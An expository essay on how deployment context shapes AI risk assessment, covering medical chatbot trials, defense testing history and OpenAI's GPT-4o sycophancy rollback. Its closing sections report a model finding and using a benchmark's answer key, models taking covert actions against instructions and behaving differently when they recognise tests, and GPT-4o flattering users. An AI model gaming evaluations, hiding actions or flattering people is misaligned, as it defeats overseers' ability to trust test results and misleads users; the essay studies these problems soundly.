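# Operational Context in the Risk Assessment of Deployed AI Systems

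## What operational context means and why risk depends on it

The operational context of an AI system consists of the people who use it, the people it affects, the tasks it is used for, and the data, software, human checks and incentives that surround it once it is deployed. Risk assessment means estimating what harm a system could do and how likely that harm is. Developers, hospitals, city governments, auditors and regulators all assess AI systems. Their methods range from fixed exams for chatbots to laws with detailed technical standards, and differ greatly in how much of the operational context they cover.

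### Risk as probability and severity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Safety engineers distinguish risk from hazard. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to do harm, and risk as the combined probability and severity of that hazard.

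Context changes both. Take an imaginary triage tool, which reads a patient's description of symptoms and recommends how urgently the patient needs care. Suppose that people use it 10,000 times a month and that it errs in 2% of uses, which makes 200 errors. In a clinic where a nurse reviews every recommendation and catches nine errors in ten, 20 errors a month reach patients. On a public website with no check, all 200 do. The sum behind both figures is:

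errors that reach patients = number of uses × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches

A laboratory test measures only the error rate, and even that may differ in deployment. Website visitors leave out details that a nurse would ask about, and if this pushed the error rate to 4%, the website's total would be 400 errors. The share of errors that a nurse catches also varies. A nurse who catches seven in ten at the end of a long shift lets 60 a month through. Severity depends on the setting too. If the tool tells a man with chest pain to rest, the mistake may delay his care by an hour in a waiting room where staff check on him, but it may kill him if he is at home alone overnight.

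### The parts of operational context

For the triage tool, an assessor would want answers to questions like these.

| Part of the context | Questions about the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Users | Does a trained nurse enter the symptoms, or a worried parent? |
| People affected | How many of the patients have a real emergency? How many are children? |
| Tasks | Does the clinic use the advice to order the queue, or to send people home? |
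| Input data | Does the tool receive typed sentences, measured vital signs, or old records? |
| Connected software | Can it only display advice, or can it also cancel appointments? |
| Human checks | Who reviews a recommendation, and do they have the time and authority to overrule it? |
| Incentives | Does management reward short queues or few missed emergencies? |

NIST takes its definition of context from ISO 9241-11, the international standard on usability. The standard defines context as the combination of users, goals, tasks and resources with the technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational environments of use. Context can also include a product's interactions with other systems. ISO's (2018) summary of the standard explains that usability is an outcome of use, so it depends on who uses a product and what they do with it. Risk also depends on these factors, so neither can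 be assessed by examining the product alone.

A usability standard starts from the user, but many people whom an AI system can harm never use it, such as benefits claimants whose files it scores or job applicants it ranks low. Risk depends on who these people are, partly because populations differ in their base rate, the share of cases that have the property someone is looking for. Suppose the triage tool misses one emergency in ten. Among 10,000 callers to family doctors, 100 of whom have an emergency, it misses 10. Among 10,000 arrivals at an emergency department, 1,000 of whom have one, the same tool misses 100.

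A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, and a system is the whole product around it, including its interface, the documents it looks up, the filters on what goes in and out, and any software it can operate. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes how the same fault has different results in different settings. A language model sometimes invents things and presents them as fact. A general-purpose model may get a piece of history wrong, a customer-service chatbot may describe a refund policy that does not exist, and a system with authority to act may pay a refund in error.

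The institute therefore advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do, with its real memory, filters and tools in place, but isolated from live services so that the test does no damage. This isolation is sensible, but it also removes real consequences from the test. Knowledge of the context is also split between the provider, which develops and supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider knows how the filters work, while the deployer knows who is on duty at night.

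### Kinds of test and what they leave out

In a laboratory test, the tester controls the conditions and nothing real is at stake. The most common laboratory test in AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare systems repeatedly with little effort. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, reviewed 28 documented deployments and found a recurring gap between strong scores and usefulness. They attribute this gap to three habits of evaluators: substituting an easy measure for the thing they care about, mistaking performance at one moment for lasting ability, and reporting averages that hide the groups for whom a system fails.

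The paper's main example is an invented coding assistant that a company might give to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports a score of 89% on coding tests and 32% faster completion of tickets. Neither figure separates senior from junior engineers or measures the effects on the security team and end users, though together they seem to justify buying the assistant. Because this is a position paper, its cases are better evidence of how scores mislead than of how often they do.

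Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Khlaaf objects to borrowing the name from cybersecurity, where a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond, as well as whether its defences hold. AI developers mostly use the term to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf would call boundary or stress testing. Such probing can find severe failures that ordinary use would take months to produce, but it gives little idea of how often they would occur, since ordinary users are not trying to cause them.

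A field test puts ordinary users in front of the system in realistic conditions. A live pilot goes further by deploying the system on a limited scale, where its outputs have real consequences and someone measures them. Post-deployment monitoring continues the measurement once the system is in use. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any measurement after a system enters at least partial operation as post-deployment monitoring. They consider it necessary because most testing before release happens in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions.

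Unlike all of these, a compliance framework is a set of required processes, documents and tests against which someone checks an organisation or product. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) distinguishes a compliance officer, who wants to know whether the organisation broke a specific rule, from an evaluator of real use, who wants to know what happens when people use the tool. The paper describes a testing service that sponsors would pay for, so Schwartz and Waters have an interest in this contrast, but it is fair, because a hospital can hold every required document and still not know how often its nurses overrule the triage tool.

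Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble the conditions of use. External validity concerns whether the results will hold, in Schwartz and Waters' words, "for my setting". A field test in one hospital can have high ecological validity and still predict results poorly at another hospital across town. Even a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without an AI tool, has this problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that findings from one model version, a narrow task and participants who already know AI well may not transfer, and that the policy stakes make broad claims tempting.

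Unlike older products, some AI models can detect that they are being evaluated, as Rao and colleagues note, so they may behave differently in use.

Much of the risk comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that is inaccurate in frost because it had no training data from freezing weather. Shifts can also occur when dirt builds up on a sensor, landscapes change in satellite images, or a sensor's software is updated. Models cannot reliably detect inputs that lie outside their training data, so they may keep producing answers with no sign that anything is wrong.

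### Developmental and operational testing

Weapons buyers faced this problem decades ago and wrote a distinction between developmental and operational testing into law. Russell Murray, a former Pentagon official, explained it to a Senate committee in October 1981, in testimony that appears in Reason's *Fighting With Failures*. In developmental testing, specialists check in near-laboratory conditions whether a weapon meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, ordinary servicemen use it in the field, in conditions as close to war as possible, to find out whether it would be useful in combat, and a weapon that passed developmental testing can still fail.

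US law still requires operational tests to use realistic conditions and "typical military users", as the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) explains. The board equates developmental testing with verification, which checks that the system meets its requirements, and operational testing with validation, which checks that it performs as intended.

Congress began to require reports of operational test results in 1971 but did not create an independent test office until 1983, according to the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998). The GAO, Congress's audit agency, attributed the office's creation to reports of conflicts of interest that had led to inadequate tests and to new systems that performed poorly in the field.

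The Council reports that programme managers win promotion by reaching the next milestone, which gives their staff reason to hold back bad news. A group of six to eight people, including the manager's representatives, decides which incidents in a test count as failures. Programmes in serious trouble may also have the smallest testing budgets, because the money goes into development. Adding a formally independent reviewer did not fully solve these problems. A 1987 audit found that the new office had in many cases copied its reports word for word from the armed services' documents.

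The same equipment can still perform differently in developmental and operational tests. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes a gap in reliability between the two, with some problems first appearing in operational tests. For AI, the Pentagon has divided testing into smaller steps. Jane Pinelis, of its digital and AI office, described four of them at a 2022 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023). Testers try the algorithm on held-out data in a laboratory, connect it to existing equipment, add the human operator, and finally run an operational test. Each step brings in another part of the context. Pinelis also favoured frequent small tests in several environments over one large test at the end.

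### Stating where a system may work

Khlaaf's 2023 paper brought a related idea from automated driving, the operational design domain, into AI risk assessment generally. An operational design domain states the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. Khlaaf argues that most assessments of algorithms examine general properties and never state such conditions. Without them, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses, and so too many possible harms, to assess. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than a generic vehicle for all purposes. A model that will serve many fields therefore needs a separate assessment for each intended use.

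The procedure starts with the field of application, then covers four more categories: the people involved, including those the model is used to judge; the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which a fault could arise or spread; protected characteristics such as race or disability; and the organisation's assets. The assessor grades each hazard's severity on four levels and its frequency on five, proposes remedies, and grades again until no undesirable risk remains.

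One of Khlaaf's worked entries covers a skin-cancer classifier trained on data that represent some groups poorly. The triggering event is the classifier's use on a patient with non-white skin, and Khlaaf rates the hazard as critical and probable. Whether that event occurs depends on who the patients are, so an assessor who looked only at the classifier's average accuracy could miss it.

The method is better at finding hazards than at measuring them. Khlaaf calls estimating likelihood an open problem and leaves it outside the paper's scope. The grades are also coarse. In an example about biased text, Khlaaf defines "occasional" as a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. If that range is read as a rate per use, it includes both the clinic's 20 errors in 10,000 and the website's 200, so the nurse's work would not change the frequency grade.

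Risk assessment has also become harder since 2023 because AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, now take on work that nobody can list in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. Organisations usually respond by restricting the agent's actions until it fits a conventional assessment. On Khlaaf's view this is good practice, though it gives up some of the generality that made the agent attractive. Organisations could instead approve each plan an agent proposes, or let it build up a record as an apprentice does, though an employer cannot hold an agent to account as it can an apprentice. European law also ties assessment to a stated use, which it calls the intended purpose.

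### How an assessment goes out of date

An assessment describes one model, in one use, in one set of surroundings, and any of these can change. The triage tool's provider may replace the model with a newer version. Nurses who have come to trust the tool may stop reading the cases it marks as routine, or patients may start asking it about their medicines. A new infection may cause symptoms that were not a sign of anything serious the year before. Singapore AISI recommends monitoring after deployment for similar reasons, and suggests keeping a set of tests to rerun. Reruns can catch damage from a new model version, but they help less when the use or surroundings change, because the test items still describe the old ones and such a change rarely has a clear date that would prompt a rerun.

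Four questions therefore apply to any assessment, whether it ends in a score or a certificate:

1. How much of real use did the assessors observe?
2. What did they miss?
3. What did the work cost, in money, in time and in risk to the people involved?
4. How long did the result hold as the model, its use and its surroundings changed?

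## Medical chatbots tested alone, with simulated patients and with people

Like the imaginary triage tool, general-purpose chatbots give people advice about their symptoms, usually with no nurse to review it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that ChatGPT receives more than 300 million health queries a week, according to 凤凰网's *医生，豆包说你诊断错了* ("Doctor, Doubao says your diagnosis is wrong", 2026), a Chinese news feature. Researchers typically measure the medical knowledge of the large language models (LLMs) behind these chatbots with questions from licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Oxford, compared that method with three others on the same medical problems, including a randomised trial with members of the public.

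### Ten scenarios and four kinds of test

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache, a possible sign of bleeding around the brain. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five courses of action was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each scenario also included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so readers had to pick out what mattered.

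The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, until every group had supplied 600 responses. They chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers marked the answer on conditions correct if any one of them was on the doctors' list.

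For comparison, the researchers gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times. They also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 simulated conversations, and they tested the models on 236 exam questions from MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, that covered the same conditions. The models typically scored above 60% on these questions, which is roughly the pass mark for human candidates.

| Test | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
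|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Person without a chatbot | more often than people with one | about as often as people with one |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group's answers named one. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions the doctors had marked as red flags.

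For a patient's safety, the choice of care matters more than the name of the illness, since someone who goes to hospital with the wrong illness in mind still reaches a doctor. The results for choice of care are less dramatic. The models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases and people were right in about 43%, with or without a chatbot, while random guessing would have been right in 20%. The chatbots therefore failed to help people choose, but the trial gives no good evidence that they made the choices worse. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

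Even following the chatbot's advice every time would have raised accuracy by only about 13 percentage points. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, found a similarly modest margin in earlier work, where language models alone were 58% to 76% accurate and laypeople 47% to 62%.

The scoring rule may also have widened the gap in naming conditions. One match was enough for a correct score and wrong guesses were not penalized, so longer lists had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, although the question asked for all they considered relevant.

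### Losses at each step of the conversation

Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When people described the case in their own words, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which led to narrow replies. One seems to have withheld details on purpose to check the chatbot's suggestions against them.

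The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot told a participant in Britain to call part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

People then had to choose among the suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Averaged over the three models, the share of cases with a relevant condition fell from 95% to 69% in the conversation, and then to about a third in the final answer. More than half of the loss came after the chatbot had suggested a relevant condition.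 A more knowledgeable model would reduce this second loss only if it made fewer wrong suggestions or made clear which one to take seriously.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier German trial that tested only the last step, people's use of the advice. In March 2024, 600 people judged how urgently a case needed care, saw advice from a program, and judged again. The cases came from real patients' own descriptions. The researchers entered each full description into ChatGPT themselves, so no user could leave anything out. Accuracy still barely changed among people who saw ChatGPT's advice, from 54.8% before to 54.2% after. Among those who saw a result from Ada, a symptom-assessment app, it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%.

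Adam Mahdi, the Oxford study's senior author, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. The Ada result suggests that people can use a program's advice when the advice is good and they know what to do with it. Kopka and colleagues chose Ada because it had done well in earlier tests, so better advice may explain part of the difference. They also entered the symptoms for participants, so ordinary users, who would enter their own, might gain less.

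### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

The exam questions in the Oxford comparison covered the same conditions as the scenarios, which should have made exam scores a better predictor of users' results. Even so, the two were largely uncorrelated across the 30 pairings of model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. Some question sets were very small, with six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain, and this noise would weaken any correlation. It does not explain why the models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores for naming conditions in all 30 pairings.

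One reason, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), is that an exam question begins after someone has turned a vague complaint into a well-formed case, whereas a patient's first message arrives before anyone has done this. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, and writes a useful summary for a clinician.

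Simulated patients could in principle cover this earlier stage, since they hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues instructed their simulated patients to use lay language, have no medical knowledge and invent no symptoms. The simulation reproduced part of the loss in naming conditions but none of the loss in choosing care, where it averaged slightly higher than the models alone. Its results also varied far less than those of people. In 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

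The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios would give people trouble. The researchers tested this with a regression, which estimates how many points the human score rises when the simulated score rises by one point. A simulation that tracked people closely would have a slope near 1. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, with margins of error of about 0.3 or more, so there was no sign of a relationship.

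This is strong evidence against one simulator, GPT-4o with a single prompt, on ten scenarios. A simulator built from transcripts of real users might do better. The researchers added the model-only tests after registering their plan for the human trial, so these comparisons are less protected against selective analysis.

In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made video lessons of up to 30 seconds on how to talk to a health chatbot. They tested the lessons first on virtual patients and then in a randomised trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, all of whom used the chatbot. Evaluators scored the conversations for the user's awareness of their own health needs. The lessons raised this score by 1.25 points among virtual patients and by 0.61 among people, from 2.34 to 2.95. In this rough comparison, the simulation predicted the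 right direction but overstated the effect about twofold.

Between the two, the team ran small pilots and found a problem that had not arisen with the virtual patients. Poor network connections in mountainous areas of Sichuan and Chongqing meant that only four of ten users there completed a consultation. The engineers then added offline functions and adapted the software to slow connections.

### Newer models and real patients

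The Oxford participants were healthy people playing patients, as Bean and colleagues acknowledge, so they felt none of the urgency or stress of a real emergency. It is unclear which way this biases the result. A person in pain has more reason to read the advice carefully and can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover, but may be too frightened to think clearly or too embarrassed to mention a symptom.

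People also use chatbots for things that the scenarios did not include. 凤凰网 reports that one night in July 2026, an emergency doctor in Jiangsu told a man with a head injury that his scan showed no bleeding. The man showed the scan report to Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, which said that it indicated bleeding and that the doctor might be wrong. The scan report mentioned a "high-density shadow", which can mean either bleeding or a harmless calcium deposit. The doctor had to bring in a neurosurgeon to repeat the explanation, and the case took half an hour, three times as long as usual. This is a single anecdote, but a test of whether people choose the right level of care would not count the extra time the doctors spent.

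A more serious objection is that all three models date from 2024 and are far behind those people use now. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, members of the team reply that studies of newer versions in patient triage suggest the same problems remain. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the failures in such studies to how researchers set up the test.

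The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is a Chinese trial whose registry entry Syfrah (2025) reproduces. It assigned 6,360 people to use either DeepSeek or a search engine on 48 scenarios. The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry, last updated that November, lists no results. The researchers planned to exclude anyone who finished implausibly fast, defined as under six minutes with the chatbot or under three with the search engine. If hurried users do worse, the higher cutoff for the chatbot could favour it.

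Trials with real patients have found benefits, though in settings where a doctor still makes the decision. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at two hospitals in western China. The trial randomly assigned patients to see a specialist with or without first being interviewed by PreA, a chatbot that wrote a report for the doctor. Among the 2,069 people in the analysis, those who used PreA on their own had consultations 28.7% shorter than those who didn't use it (3.14 minutes against 4.41). They also rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 against 3.44 on a five-point scale).

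PreA saved doctors' time, but patients first spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot. The control group was also a weak comparison, because its doctors received a report with only the patient's age and sex. A paper questionnaire might have produced some of the same benefit. Still, PreA ran on a small model from the GPT-4 generation, so the benefit did not depend on a stronger model than Oxford's. It came in a setting where the chatbot asked the questions and a specialist read the answers.

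*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model in Boston. AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, interviewed 100 patients by text in the days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asks about gaps in the patient's account and checks its summary with the patient before it offers possible diagnoses, so the result depends less on patients knowing which symptoms matter. For the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, its list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 cases. Its first choice matched in 55.

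A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules, although supervisors added a clarification or correction three times. Zero stops in 100 conversations is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study had no control group, and its patients were easier to serve than the general public. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental-health complaints, known pregnancies, people whose main language was not English and people without a computer or similar device.

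Even in this selected group, two people had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their appointment record. The human check was also weaker than the study design suggested. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they reported having no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit.

Before answering, the chatbot in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) asks users for context they have left out. In a study of 130 people, participants preferred it to the model it was built on and found it more helpful and more efficient. But people may prefer a chatbot that does not improve their decisions.

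There is still little evidence on patients' own choices of care, and few studies observe those choices directly. Cotte and colleagues followed users of an AI symptom assessment platform and compared their intentions with the care they actually sought. Xi (2026), summarizing the study for *2 Minute Medicine*, reports that users became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice relied largely on stated intentions.

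The Oxford result therefore does not measure how current chatbots perform. The later trials make it plausible that a chatbot that interviews patients well can help, especially when a clinician reviews the outcome. None of them settles whether a person alone at home chooses the right care more often with a 2026 chatbot than with a search engine.

### The cost of human trials and the uses of cheaper tests

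The Oxford team paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for the 1,298 whose answers they used. They also needed seven doctors to prepare the scenarios and answers, approval from an ethics committee, informed consent from every participant and three small pilots to refine the instructions. The team had to replace 98 participants because the models failed to respond in time.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in less than eight weeks, from 21 August to 14 October 2024. The journal received the paper in May 2025, accepted it in October and published it in February 2026, almost 16 months after the last participant finished. Most of the delay came from analysis, writing and review. A developer that tested its own product this way could act on the results much sooner.

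Trials with patients are slower and need more staff. The Boston study took from April to November 2025 to complete 100 conversations, and seven physicians shared the supervision. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers doubled the initial $25 payment. Halfway through, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash to reduce delays. They expected little loss of quality, but the published figures combine results from both models.

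Benchmarks and simulations avoid most of these costs, and a developer can rerun them on every new version. They suit questions about the software itself. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025), for example, tested whether a chatbot could follow the American Medical Association's flowcharts through varied styles of conversation. The chatbot did so correctly in 99.10% of 37,200 simulated cases. No developer could recruit enough people to run that many cases for each new version. A model that does badly even when given the full scenario is also unlikely to help a confused patient, so these tests can rule out weak systems before anyone pays for a trial.

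A human test after each major release need not be expensive either. Kopka and colleagues collected their data in three days and paid each participant at most €0.59, or about €350 for all 600. Their study tested only how people respond to finished advice, so a developer would still need live conversations to find out what users leave out.

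## Release testing of a general-purpose chatbot: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. ChatGPT has no single setting of use, unlike a symptom checker, which has one task for testers to imitate. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of the company's two accounts of the episode. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the release checks and explains why they did not stop the launch.

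The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI traces the problem to training, in which it scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards responses that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

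### The checks before release

OpenAI began with offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide whether to release an update measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's in-house experts also talked to the new model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that they were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy.

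The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a clearer warning. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found the version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. If they are right, the expert check found the problem and managers mishandled the finding.

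The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI reports no failure in these evaluations. It also tested for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but used those results mainly to track progress. It reserved red teaming for the most advanced models and for risky new products.

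Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old one. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version. Four employees told the Times that people were also more likely to come back to it daily.

This last check was a live pilot with high ecological validity. It still failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them. The ratings were also poor independent evidence because OpenAI had used the same kind of rating to train the model, so the model had already learned to score well on them.

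OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the update, which had good quantitative test results but made a few experts uneasy. It released the update and later called this decision "the wrong call".

### Withdrawal and new rules

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

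Monitoring after release found within three days what the earlier checks had missed or discounted, because the flattery was frequent and easy to mock. Neither the ratings nor the complaints were suited to detecting slower harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, and that the late-March version it restored was also sycophantic. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live too briefly to explain most of these cases, and a list of cases cannot show how many would have happened anyway.

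OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, sometimes invite volunteers to try a version early, and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The new tests were in place by August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the model's safety testing, reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of realistic messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy in real responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The laboratory result was therefore a good guide to the direction and rough size of the change in real use. However, OpenAI had also used a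 sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model trained that way may learn to avoid the flattery that the score detects while keeping subtler kinds.

### Behaviour that nobody tested for

OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to the Times. OpenAI therefore knew about the risk but had no check for it that could stop a release.

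Adding a test for each known problem helps, and the GPT-5 results suggest it helped here. But a list of such tests can never be complete for a general-purpose chatbot, partly because people's uses for it change. OpenAI writes that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Flattery matters more when someone is deciding whether to leave a marriage than when they are fixing a spreadsheet. The company's tests had not kept up with this change in the operational context.

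### Small failure rates and large numbers of users

The sycophancy of April 2025 was common enough for a suitable test to find it easily. Other failures are too rare. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations, and that testers hold 1,000 conversations with it. The chance that they see the failure at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

At ten million conversations a day, the same failure would occur about 1,000 times a day. Running more test conversations helps only if they resemble the ones in which the failure occurs. A small share of users can also be a large number of people. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which the Times calculates as 560,000 people.

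Benchmarks can also hide failures by giving a model only one try at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions, running each question six times. Most people find the questions easy; one asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But the calculated chance that they would answer all four questions in a group correctly, on every one of four tries, averaged only 86%, and was 92% for the best model.

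If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. One careful test will find the first kind of failure, but the second can go undetected through several tests and then appear in use.

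These figures do not measure error rates in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. People correctly answered 91% of the original questions (one per group). The result matters most for automated work, where a company may run nearly the same task thousands of times with nobody checking the output.

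### Models that recognise tests

Drug trials hide from patients whether they are receiving the real treatment, because knowing could change how they respond. AI evaluators now have a similar problem, because a model that recognizes a test may respond differently. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred from the style of some web-research questions that they belonged to a benchmark. The model then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

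*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) combines this incident with other evidence from AI developers. Some models state in their written reasoning that they are probably being tested. In others, researchers have found unstated internal signs of this recognition, far more often in tests than in real conversations. The most important evidence comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, because it changed the model's awareness directly. The experiment showed that recognizing a test can make a model look safer than it is. The model took more covert actions against its instructions when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning.

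The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Vishwarupe and colleagues explain that the report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that current tests can be an unreliable guide to real-world behaviour. Test recognition is one cause of this gap. GPT-4o's flattery, which went unmeasured, is also an example of the gap, though nothing suggests that the model recognised its tests.

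Running the same test more often does not solve the problem. Suppose a model acts deceptively in 5% of test cases and its developer will accept 10%. If the model deceives less when it recognises a test, the rate in use could be 25%, and a thousand repetitions would still give 5%. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore distinguish between claims about what a model can do and claims about how often it will do it in use. If a model does something dangerous in a test, it can do it, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim about how often it will do so in use needs evidence that recognising the test made little difference to its behaviour.

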